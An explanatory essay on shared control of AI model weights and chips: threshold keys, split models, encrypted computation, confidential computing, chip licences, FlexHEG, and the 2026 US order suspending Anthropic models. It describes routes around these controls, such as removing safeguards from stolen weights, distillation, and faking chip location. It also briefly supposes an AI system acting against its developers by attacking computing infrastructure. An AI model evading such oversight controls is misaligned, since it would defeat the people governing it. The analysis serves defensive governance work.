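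A thief needs hardware to run stolen weights. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits in the memory of 13 Nvidia H100 chips, or two eight-chip servers. Most individuals couldn't afford that, but a government or a medium-sized company could. Stolen weights lose commercial value as better models appear, but they remain just as capable. They may even become more dangerous, because a thief can remove a model's safeguards with relatively little extra training, as Gil Gekker, Rachel Steratore and colleagues point out in *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda based on interviews with industry and government.

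### Splitting the file or its key

Suppose any five of seven keyholders can recover a one-terabyte file of model weights. Shamir shares of the file itself would take up seven terabytes in total, so the developer would encrypt the file and split only the 32-byte key. The seven key shares would take up 224 bytes in total.

This works well for a model that nobody is using. A developer that has withdrawn a model, or decided not to release it, can keep the encrypted file for years and give the key shares to people it doesn't employ. Losing too many shares would make the model unrecoverable, but it wouldn't interrupt any service.

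For a model in service, the quorum controls only decryption. If the developer runs 100 copies on 16 chips each, the decrypted weights are in the memory of 1,600 chips, and anyone who can read the memory of one group of 16 can take the model without the keyholders' approval. The keyholders could insist on approving every restart, but if each copy restarts once a month, they would get more than three requests a day and would soon want software to answer for them.

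Weights are easier to guard than keys in one way, because they are much larger. Someone can carry a key out of a building on a slip of paper, whereas copying a terabyte of weights through a connection limited to 10 megabits per second takes more than nine days. That connection can still carry roughly 200,000 words of answers per second, so the limit need not slow service to customers. A thief could shorten the nine days by storing each parameter less precisely, and the limit doesn't stop someone from walking out with a disk.

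### Dividing the model into pieces

Stronger designs are meant to keep any one party from ever having the readable weights. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) calls this goal shared model governance, in which nobody can train or run the model unless all parties agree.

The simplest design gives each party different layers of the model, which are the successive steps of its calculation. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes this design for two parties, Alice and Bob.

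1. Alice holds the first layer. She runs the input through it and sends Bob the result, a list of numbers called activations.
2. Bob runs the activations through the remaining layers and gets the answer.
3. During training, Bob also calculates how the answer should have differed, adjusts his layers and sends the corrections for the first layer back to Alice.

When two parties each hold part of a model, either can stop it by refusing to take part. The arithmetic is the same as for an undivided model, so the only extra work is sending numbers between them.

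However, Alice's piece is not a share in Shamir's sense, because it contains real information about the model. Bob could replace the missing layer with random numbers and retrain the model. Martic and colleagues tested this by erasing parts of trained models and measuring how much retraining was needed to restore them. For two image-recognition models, restoring full performance took about 40 per cent of the original training, and restoring partial performance often took much less. The number of erased parameters had little effect on the amount of retraining needed, so a party can't make itself safer just by holding a larger piece.

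The models were small by today's standards, and Martic and colleagues regarded 40 per cent as an upper limit because they had tried only a few retraining methods. Even if the figure held for a model that cost 100 million dollars to train, a dishonest partner would save 60 million. Splitting therefore makes theft more expensive, but it offers less protection as training gets cheaper.

The parties can set a threshold by holding overlapping pieces of the model. If three parties divide the model into thirds and each holds two of them, any two parties can run it. But each party is then missing only one third, which is all it would have to restore to run the model alone.

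A thief can also collect the pieces one at a time. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) prevents this with a method that resembles refreshing shares. Suppose one party's piece multiplies its input by 3 and the next party's piece multiplies the result by 4, so together they multiply by 12. The parties agree on a random number, say 2. The first party doubles its factor to 6, the second halves its own to 2, and both delete the random number. The new pieces still multiply by 12 together, but the old first piece and the new second one multiply by 6, and the new first piece and the old second one multiply by 24. With real models, the parties use large random matrices instead of the number 2.

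Making 10,000 such changes did not change the output quality of two models with about half a billion and one billion parameters. Changing the pieces every 30 seconds slowed answers by 3 per cent and used 10 per cent more memory. Attackers who tried to repair a mismatched set of pieces by retraining needed at least 60 per cent as much text as training the model from scratch.

Long and colleagues consider a large network of strangers who train a model together. Suppose the model has ten stages with three copies of each, and an attacker controls 1 per cent of the computers and keeps rejoining under new names. The attacker would probably have seen every stage after a few dozen attempts if the pieces stayed fixed. If the pieces keep changing, Long and colleagues' formula gives the attacker about a one in 29,000 chance of success over a million changes, which would take almost a year.

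But if the attacker controls 10 per cent of the computers, the same formula offers almost no protection, because the attacker can hold matching pieces at the same moment. If a handful of companies or states shared control, each would have far more than 10 per cent, so they would have to fix in advance who may hold which stage. They could still rebuild the model if they all conspired.

A model that nobody can take away may also be hard to switch off. To stop the ten-stage model, objectors need to control all three copies of at least one stage. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), an earlier proposal for such models, calls this the "no-off problem".

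### Calculating with shares

Secure multi-party computation gives each party a random-looking share of every weight, so one party's shares reveal nothing about the weights and give it no head start in retraining. Suppose a weight is 7, split into 3 and 4, and the input is 5. If both parties know the input, each multiplies its share by 5, and the results, 15 and 20, add up to the right product, 35.

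If the input is secret too, they need help from random numbers prepared beforehand, known as a Beaver triple. In this case the numbers are 2, 3 and their product, 6, and each party has only a share of each. The parties reveal the weight minus the first number, which is 5, and the input minus the second, which is 2. Neither difference reveals anything, because the numbers subtracted were random. The product is then

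6 + 5 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 2 = 35

and each party can work out its share of this sum from what it holds. Every multiplication uses up fresh random numbers. A model with seven billion parameters needs about seven billion multiplications for each token, a word or part of a word.

Other steps are harder still, because a model often has to check whether a number is above some limit, and the parties must do this without learning the number. Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, identify these steps as the main remaining overhead on modern chips, and they made the whole calculation 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast as the best comparable system. But they assume by default that the weights are public, because they want to protect the customer's prompt. Most of this research has the same aim, so its results tend to understate the overhead of protecting the model.

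Running a model this way is already too slow to be practical. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security methods for hosted models, PUMA was the first system to run a seven-billion-parameter model this way, and it took about five minutes per token. At that rate, a 300-token answer would take 25 hours. If the time grew in proportion to the parameter count, a trillion-parameter model would need about 12 hours per token. PUMA also assumes that the three parties follow the rules, though they may try to learn more than they should. Partners who distrust each other would need protection against cheating, which would make the system even slower.

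Homomorphic encryption lets a single computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The parties could encrypt the weights, let anyone run the model, and require a quorum to decrypt each answer. But if one key protects both the answers and the weights, the same quorum could decrypt the weights and keep them.

Themis, a system presented in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026), takes about six minutes to run a 128-token prompt through a model with eight billion parameters on one H100 chip. This is 4.5 times as fast as the system it was compared with, but the same chip takes less than a tenth of a second without encryption. Themis encrypts the prompt, not the weights. *TurboFHE* (2026) spreads computation on encrypted data over several chips, which shortens the wait but doesn't remove the extra computation that encryption requires.

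Neither method is practical for a large model in daily use. They may suit a small model that answers a few important questions a day, if the parties can wait for hours.

### Demanding a signature before each answer

A quorum could instead sign each permitted prompt, and the model's software could run only prompts with a valid signature. This would restore the controls that work for signing keys, including thresholds, expiry dates and a record of who approved what.

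A signature check fails if the user has the weights, because the user can find the line of software that performs the check and delete it, as Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) explain in *OML*. The check would have to be so entangled with the model's calculations that removing it would ruin the model. *OML* proves that this is possible in theory with indistinguishability obfuscation, a method of scrambling programs, but nobody can yet apply it to a program as large as an AI model. The paper's working version does not prevent unauthorised use. It plants hidden responses in the model that let the owner recognise an unauthorised copy later, much as a tracer recognises a leaked share.

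They also proved that no such scheme can withstand an attacker with unlimited computing power who can ask the model unlimited questions, because the answers eventually reveal how it behaves. The practical version of this attack is called distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. It works against every design that gives customers useful answers, including all those above. A competitor can therefore copy much of what the model can do even if a quorum fully protects the file.

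### Chips that keep the weights locked

If users could remove a check in software, designers can put it in a chip that users can't alter. Confidential computing does this with existing hardware. The chip sets aside an isolated area that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. Seven keyholders could use this area to share control of a model's weights.

1. They agree on a program that runs the model, and record its hash.
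2. The chip loads the program into the isolated area and signs a report that includes the hash, using a key that the manufacturer built in. This is called attestation.
3. Each keyholder checks the report and, if the hash is right, sends their share of the decryption key in a form that only this chip can read.
4. Once five shares have arrived, the program puts the key together and decrypts the weights inside the isolated area.

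The keyholders can thus decide how the model may be used as well as when to decrypt it. They could approve a program that blocks export of the weights, keeps a log and deletes the key after a week unless a quorum renews its approval. This would put a time limit on access to the weights, provided the chip enforces the program's rules.

The chip does ordinary arithmetic, so the slowdown is tiny compared with that of calculating on shares. Gekker and colleagues list thorough performance measurements among the remaining work. They also note that engineers who can't look inside the isolated area find it hard to monitor a fault or investigate an attack.

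Security is the bigger problem. As with the root's HSMs, the quorum is only as secure as the hardware and firmware that enforce it, and an AI chip is far more complicated than an HSM. Gekker and colleagues count dozens of components in a typical system, any one of which could expose the weights if an attacker compromised it. Researchers have repeatedly broken the protected areas of processors, sometimes by tampering with the hardware. The company that runs the data centre holds the chips, so the keyholders are relying on the chips to resist the company they may want to restrain. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart expected that two countries could use this method to run only code that both had approved, but warned that existing chips may not withstand a well-resourced state.

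Gekker and colleagues propose a purpose-built device, the secure weight module. It would store the weights and do all the calculations inside a tamper-resistant case, much as an HSM does for a key. The developer would encrypt the weights for particular modules, so a stolen file would be useless on any other chip. The module would have no operating system and no command for reading out the weights. They aim to keep the slowdown below 10 per cent.

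Nobody has built one, and Gekker and colleagues think it is several years from production. They cite estimates of 18 months to four years for tamper resistance that could stop a state. Several of them work for a company that sells security services to AI laboratories, which gives them a reason to stress the threat but little reason to exaggerate how long a solution will take. FIPS 140-3, the standard that the root's new HSMs meet, was not written with state attackers explicitly in mind.

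Modules break, so the developer would also need another copy of the weights to load into replacements, and whoever controls that copy could use the weights without a module. The root's operators face the same problem with their backups. A device that only runs finished models also can't protect the weights during training.

### Approving copies

A quorum can practically approve every copy of the weights, though not every answer the model gives, because a laboratory makes copies far less often than it answers customers. Copying normally requires a storage system to release the file, and that system can require the keyholders' signature first. Most of the methods for signing keys therefore apply here, and a laboratory could follow the root's procedure quite closely.

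1. An engineer writes a request that names the file by its hash, the destination, the reason and a date after which the request is void.
2. Keyholders from different departments check the request on separate equipment and confirm it with the destination by another route, such as a phone call.
3. Three of five sign it, with a scheme that identifies the signers.
4. The storage system checks the signatures, encrypts the file for the destination alone and releases it.
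5. The system adds an entry to an append-only log, which people outside the engineering team monitor.
6. The destination confirms the hash. If the transfer was a move, witnesses watch staff erase the old copy.

If a keyholder leaves or loses a device, the laboratory removes their public key from the storage system, and the old key immediately stops working. The laboratory can also configure servers to load only weights with a signed hash, which stops an intruder from replacing the approved model with an altered one. These measures don't stop someone who bypasses the storage system and reads the weights from the chips' memory. The log also can't show that no other copy exists.

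AI laboratories already use some elements of shared control. In May 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that two people had to authorise access to the weights of its most capable model, and that it was limiting outgoing traffic. It aimed these measures mainly at non-state attackers. Gekker and colleagues expect security against the most capable states to take more than five years.

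Splitting control between two colleagues can protect the weights from one dishonest employee. It offers less protection from the company's management because the colleagues, like ICANN's staff, count as one party. Outside keyholders would change that, but Anthropic's commitments to the US government in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) don't include any. The company promised early access for testing, quick warnings about ways around its safeguards, staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a voluntary security standard. These commitments give the government information but no vote on where the weights go.

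AI agents could weaken approval by several people. If two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of malicious requests, and their mistakes are independent, only 1 per cent will get past both. If the reviewers are two copies of the same AI model, they are likely to make the same mistakes, and close to 10 per cent could get past both. Gekker and colleagues also warn that people approving a stream of requests from agents will start approving them without looking. A laboratory can avoid both problems by keeping the number of copies low enough for people to examine each request, and by not counting an AI reviewer towards the threshold.

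### Stopping a service and recalling copies

Customers of a hosted model send prompts to the company's computers and never receive the weights. The company can therefore stop the service for everyone at once, though it can't recall a copy of the weights that someone else already has.

The US government used this in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of a new model: Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was for selected partners in cyber defence. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, the company received a government order to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced the same day that it would disable both models for all customers and keep its other models available. The company later said that the order took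 effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The order was a letter from the Commerce Department to one company. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence to export something. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the rules did not require them to.

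The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected that the technique was narrow and that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but it also named the models it tested, so others can check. One was Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that an order to Anthropic doesn't affect.

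On 26 June the department let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). By then Anthropic had been working with the government on a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

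It is doubtful that the department had the power to do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that export rules cover the release of a technology, and that a customer who reads a model's answers never sees the weights. The department could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model through distillation, but under its own earlier rules, merely potential access is not a release. The essay accepts that direct access to the weights, which some employees have, probably does count as a release. The legal distinction is therefore much the same as the technical one, between using a service and holding a copy. One customer, a legal technology company, sued over the order on 23 June.

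One department could order the stop and decide when the service could resume, and one company could carry out the order, so no threshold applied at any point. This made the stop very fast, which would be valuable if a model were doing serious harm. A mistaken order could also take a product away from hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's estimate, and only a court could refuse it. Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

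A shared procedure could keep most of the speed by letting one body stop a service for a few days and requiring several to agree to a longer stop. It would need no new cryptography, since the company can act on signed orders as easily as on a letter. But it would work only while the company and its cloud providers had the only copies. If someone had stolen the weights between 9 and 12 June, the order would have cut off every customer without stopping the thief from running the model.

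## Shared control of AI chips and training runs

A thief with stolen weights still needs chips to run them, and a developer needs thousands of chips to train a new model. Nobody can copy a chip the way they copy a file. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) adds that large data centres are hard to hide and that a few companies dominate key steps in making chips.

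Designers can also build a chip that won't run until it has checked a signature. The DNS root's keyholders matter because resolvers reject data without a valid signature, and here the chip takes the resolver's place, with the public key inside it as its trust anchor. Compute fits this comparison better than weights do, because someone who holds a file of weights can delete any check that the software performs, while a chip's owner can't delete a check that is part of the circuit, though they may be able to attack it.

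### Signatures before a training run

Sastry and colleagues suggest dividing control of a training run's "start switch" among several parties.

1. The developer describes the planned run to the parties that hold signing keys, such as regulators, independent auditors or an international body.
2. Each party assesses the risk and either signs the workload, the job that the chips are to do, or refuses.
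3. The chips check the signatures and start only if every party has signed.

They call the idea speculative and think only extreme scenarios might justify it. Their precedent is the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon unusable until several authorised people unlock it. But governments fit these locks to weapons in their own custody, whereas the company or state that a lock on an AI chip is meant to restrain would often hold the chip itself.

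Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how ordinary regulation could develop into an approval requirement. Companies would first notify the government of large runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually need permission, as they do for rocket launches. He expected only a few companies to attempt the largest runs, once or twice a year each. People could study every request even if there were several times as many.

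If every party has to sign, each has a veto, and one lost key blocks all future runs. A threshold signature would solve both problems without any change to the chip, because the chip would receive one ordinary signature.

The signers also have to know what they are approving. A full description of a run contains trade secrets, so Sastry and colleagues suggest research into zero-knowledge proofs of particular claims about the run. Runs also change after they start, because engineers fix bugs and adjust the data. A signature on the exact program would be void after the first fix, so the signers would have to approve limits, such as a maximum amount of computation.

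A single chip can't measure the size of the whole training run. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, about 3,900 chips would reach that figure in a month. Each chip would do only a tiny part of the work, so a developer could disguise one large run as thousands of small ones.

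One remedy is to restrict the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry a model's answers but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. However, new training methods need less communication. Ansari cites startups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

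### Checking a licence inside the chip

A licence can cover a chip's work in general instead of a particular run. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a version that uses the chip's firmware.

1. When the chip starts up, the firmware looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks the signature on the licence with the regulator's public key.
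3. The licence grants an allowance of work, and the chip records how much it has done.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip looks for another licence and halts if it finds none.

A chip can count its own clock cycles, but it might have to rely on its owner for the date. At 1.5 billion cycles a second, a licence for 30 days of constant use would allow about 3.9 × 10¹⁵ cycles. An owner who used the chip only half the time could make the licence last 60 days, so a licence measured in cycles does not end on a fixed day.

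*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) moves the check from firmware into thousands of "security blocks" spread across the chip, each of which controls a piece of essential circuitry. A block generates a random number for each licence request, so nobody can reuse an old licence. When a block's allowance reaches zero, it halts its circuitry and the chip stops working properly.

According to Ansari, checking an ECDSA signature takes about 9,000 logic gates, the basic circuits that combine bits. A whole block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would therefore use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100.

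The blocks contain only a public key, so someone who takes a chip apart can't use what they find to forge licences for other chips. The design wires this key permanently into the chip, which rules out a rollover. The keyholders could still refresh their shares or pass them to successors, because neither changes the public key. But thieves who obtained the signing key could license every such chip for the rest of its life, and if the keyholders lost too many shares, all the chips would eventually stop for good.

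ECDSA is also an awkward choice because it is the hardest common signature method to use jointly, and a future quantum computer could break it while the chips are still in use. Designers could avoid joint signing by storing seven public keys in the chip and having the chip check for five separate signatures. This would also identify the signers, but nobody could replace a keyholder's key.

### FlexHEG

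Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a more adaptable device, FlexHEG, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. The device puts the AI chip and a second chip, the guarantee processor, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt data, keep records and block work that breaks a rule. If someone opens the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can also blow microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently.

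These devices could measure the total computation in a training run spread across many chips. Each guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt to its results, recording how much computation went into them, and the next device adds its own computation to that count. The devices have to avoid counting anything twice. If a result that took 5 units of computation goes to two chips, and each adds 3 units, the total is 11, but adding the two receipts would give 16 because both include the original 5. With a correct count, the devices can block any step that would take a model over an agreed limit.

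The chip's owner, a quorum of states or anyone in between could hold the power to change the rules. An update by several states would work roughly as follows.

1. The states agree on a rule, for example that developers must test large models for dangerous capabilities at regular intervals during training.
2. Programmers write the rule into new firmware. The design is open source, so every state can inspect it.
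3. Certain key states, or a large majority of all participants, sign the firmware.
4. The devices check the signatures and install it. A device that goes too long without an update, perhaps three months, stops working.

The last step prevents owners from keeping the old rules by ignoring updates. These rules normally apply to everyone. Petrie and colleagues also describe operating licences, which could depend on facts that a device can't observe, such as whether a developer passed an audit. A licence might need signatures from every government in a group, from a majority, or from any one of them. If one signature is enough, every government would have to refuse to sign to stop a developer.

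States that don't want outsiders to set their rules could make binding commitments, in which each locks its own devices into a rule for a fixed period, with no way to end it early, on condition that the others do the same. If they promised to renew well before the period ended, the others would have early warning when a state failed to renew.

A state that makes its own chips could still leave the agreement by producing some without the device. Petrie and colleagues calculate that an agreement would be stable if the participants see at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe without coordination, if cheating gives at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the race, and if winning is at most about 1.5 times as good as the existing balance of power. The margin is small. If catastrophe and defeat are both worth nothing, cheating at those limits is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or 1.01 times as much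 as staying. At the same odds, a government that thought winning was twice as good as the existing balance would have a clear reason to cheat.

### What exists in 2026

The parts that already work mostly leave control with one company or government. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms in April 2026, and the table combines some of those ratings with other examples.

| Mechanism | State of development |
|---|---|
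| Cloud companies denying customers access | In daily use |
| Signed firmware and attestation on the Nvidia H100 | On the market, but not secure enough against a state with physical access |
| Location checks based on response times | Possible soon with software |
| Off-switch for a leased model | Demonstrated in 2023 on ordinary processors |
| Chip licences and embedded off-switches | Detailed designs, but years of development needed |
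| FlexHEG | Design, with research still needed |
| Approval of training runs by several parties | No prototype |

*Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment*, from the non-profit Future of Life Institute and the company Mithril Security, describes a 2023 demonstration in which a customer runs a model on its own computers but cannot read the weights. The model's owner receives reliable usage figures and is the only party that can switch the model off. The demonstration ran on Intel processors rather than AI chips and needed further protection against some hardware attacks.

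Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. If work began in earnest now, the controls would become widespread between 2032 and the end of 2034.

### When nobody renews a licence

Petrie and colleagues argue that expiry is the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. The owner controls what information reaches the device, so they could block a message telling it to stop. But if the device needs a signed renewal to keep running, blocking messages won't produce one. Similarly, in DNSSEC, an attacker who controls a resolver's traffic can hide the revocation of a key but can't extend an expired signature.

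If nobody renews the DNS root's signatures, lookups fail around the world. A blocking set there can only do harm, so ICANN has a way to proceed without its crypto officers. By contrast, chips stop when a training licence expires, so a blocking set can enforce a pause without the developer's cooperation, provided the hardware withstands attack.

An override like ICANN's would let a developer sign for absent licensors and so ignore any pause. The group therefore has to accept the risk of deadlock.

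Stopping is a reasonable default for a new training run, which can usually resume later from a saved copy. Stopping chips that run a service hospitals depend on could be dangerous. Petrie and colleagues suggest a "baseline ruleset" that would remain in force after a licence expires. The rules could permit clusters too small to be dangerous and specific jobs that authorities have signed as safe, such as running an approved model with its safeguards. But these permissions would be hard to withdraw if the approved model later turned out to be dangerous.

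The length of the licences determines how quickly a refusal takes effect. If they last 90 days and renewals are spread evenly, half the chips will still be running 45 days after the licensors stop signing. With seven-day licences, all the chips would stop within a week, but a week's disruption among the licensors could also stop them by accident. The root's operators leave months of margin because a lapse would be a disaster, but licensors of training runs could manage with less.

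### Seven licensors and five signatures

Suppose seven public bodies license large training runs, any five can issue a licence, and each licence lasts 30 days of constant use.

| Situation | Can the group issue licences? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five agree and two object | Yes | Runs start and continue |
| Three refuse | No | Runs stop as their licences expire |
| Three are absent | No | The same, although nobody wanted a pause |
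| Someone forces three to refuse | No | The same |
| Someone forces three to sign | Only if two more agree | An unwanted run needs two more signatures |
| Someone copies three keys | Yes, because the real holders can still sign | No pause, but the thief needs only two more keys |

An attacker could stop the system much more easily than misuse it. If the chance of compromising each keyholder is 5 per cent, as assumed earlier, an attacker is about 600 times as likely to control the three licensors needed to block all runs as the five needed to license a forbidden one.

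Absence is a greater risk. If each licensor had a 20 per cent chance of being unavailable at each monthly renewal, the chance of at least one unwanted pause in a year would be 85 per cent. If licensors could instead sign remotely over two weeks, and each had a 2 per cent chance of being unreachable for the whole period, the yearly risk would fall to about 0.3 per cent.

A permanent loss is more serious because the four remaining licensors could not transfer the key to new people without a fifth share. The group should therefore replace each departing member immediately.

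Ansari lists the unresponsive signatory as an unsolved problem. The chip can't treat a licensor's silence as consent after a deadline, because it can't detect whether the owner blocked a refusal.

Three of the seven licensors can force a pause by refusing to sign, but a pause with only three refusals is fragile. If the other four sign, the developer needs only one more signature and can concentrate on whichever of the three is easiest to persuade or threaten. If four refuse, the developer has to win over two of them. As in any 5 of 7 group, no country should have more than two of the licensors.

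### Vetoes, tampering and older chips

Sastry and colleagues recognise that sharing the start switch could both spread power and concentrate it. No company could take a dangerous step alone, but any party with a veto could hold back a valuable technology. They cite past cases where well-intentioned vetoes blocked progress towards the goals they were meant to serve.

With a 5-of-7 threshold, no single licensor can block a run, but any three acting together can, and they could demand unrelated political favours in exchange for a licence. If the threshold were lowered to four, blocking a run would take four licensors. A public log of refusals with reasons would make such bargaining more visible. Neither change helps countries outside the group, which would have to buy chips that other governments could disable. Ansari regards this as the main objection to remote disablement and expects many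 states to find it unacceptable.

Physical attack is a problem because a chip's owner can work on the chip in private for as long as they like. FlexHEG's enclosure is easier to strengthen than thousands of scattered security blocks, but its guarantee processor is a single point of failure. Ansari argues that the realistic aim is to make tampering evident rather than impossible, as nuclear inspectors do. This could be enough for large training runs, because a laboratory that needed a day to alter each chip would take 27 years to alter 10,000 one at a time. A software flaw would be far worse, because the owner could exploit it on every chip at once.

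None of these designs controls the chips that people already own. Owners could refuse a firmware update that adds a licence check. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could develop one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and retrofit it to existing chips, but the engineers would need access to those chips. Until then, inspectors could count chips and install cameras, which requires political agreement but no new technology.

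If the world's computing power doubled every year and all new chips had the controls, older chips would provide a sixteenth of the total after four years. But they would still be as powerful as they are today, and Sastry and colleagues note that better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a post opposing kill switches in chips, days after Chinese officials had questioned the company about possible back doors. He argued that a built-in switch would be a permanent flaw outside the user's control, and that it would help hackers and give customers a reason to distrust American technology. He rejected the comparison with remotely wiping a lost phone, which is an optional feature that the user controls.

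Reber also cited the Clipper chip, a US government encryption device from 1993. Its designers split control between two agencies, each holding half of the key that would let investigators decrypt messages. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption while blocking the government's access.

Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips without such controls, but Sastry and colleagues also warn that criminals, or an AI system acting against its developers' wishes, could use a disabling mechanism to attack computing infrastructure.

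The danger is greatest if chips obey a command to stop, because anyone who stole the signing key could shut them all down at once. With expiring licences, an attacker has to stop licensors from signing until the existing allowances run out, which gives people time to respond. FlexHEG's updates reintroduce some of this danger, because an attacker with five stolen keys in a 5 of 7 group could approve firmware that disables every device, and five honest licensors could do the same by approving faulty firmware. The devices could reduce this risk by installing each update in stages, with a delay between stages.

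Nvidia's critics have focused on location tracking, which can work without giving anyone the power to turn a chip off. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in a proposed US law "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the law, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

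Nvidia has since moved towards tracking. On 30 November 2026 it announced that foreign companies specialising in AI cloud services would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). This supports Foster's account of what is feasible, but it doesn't address Reber's objection to kill switches.

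### Chip-security law in the United States

The proposed law is the Chip Security Act, which congressional leaders want to include in the annual defence bill with two other bills that would restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). They were still awaiting a vote on 7 December, when IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported a sponsor's appeal to pass them.

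In March, a House committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act that would give the Commerce Department a year to require a way of verifying whether exported AI chips had been illegally diverted (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). The department could choose periodic audits or a location check, among other methods. In a location check, a server sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted the chip's private key could fake its location.

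Rehman, who has no legal background, argues that inspections should be random because owners could move incriminating equipment before a periodic audit. The criticism is sound, since a predictable inspection mainly shows where the chips are that day.

The quoted requirement concerns where chips are. It doesn't require chips to check a licence before working, and it gives other countries no part in the decisions. China's government has denounced the three measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). If the United States first develops these controls to enforce its own export rules, it may later find it harder to persuade China that a shared version would be neutral.
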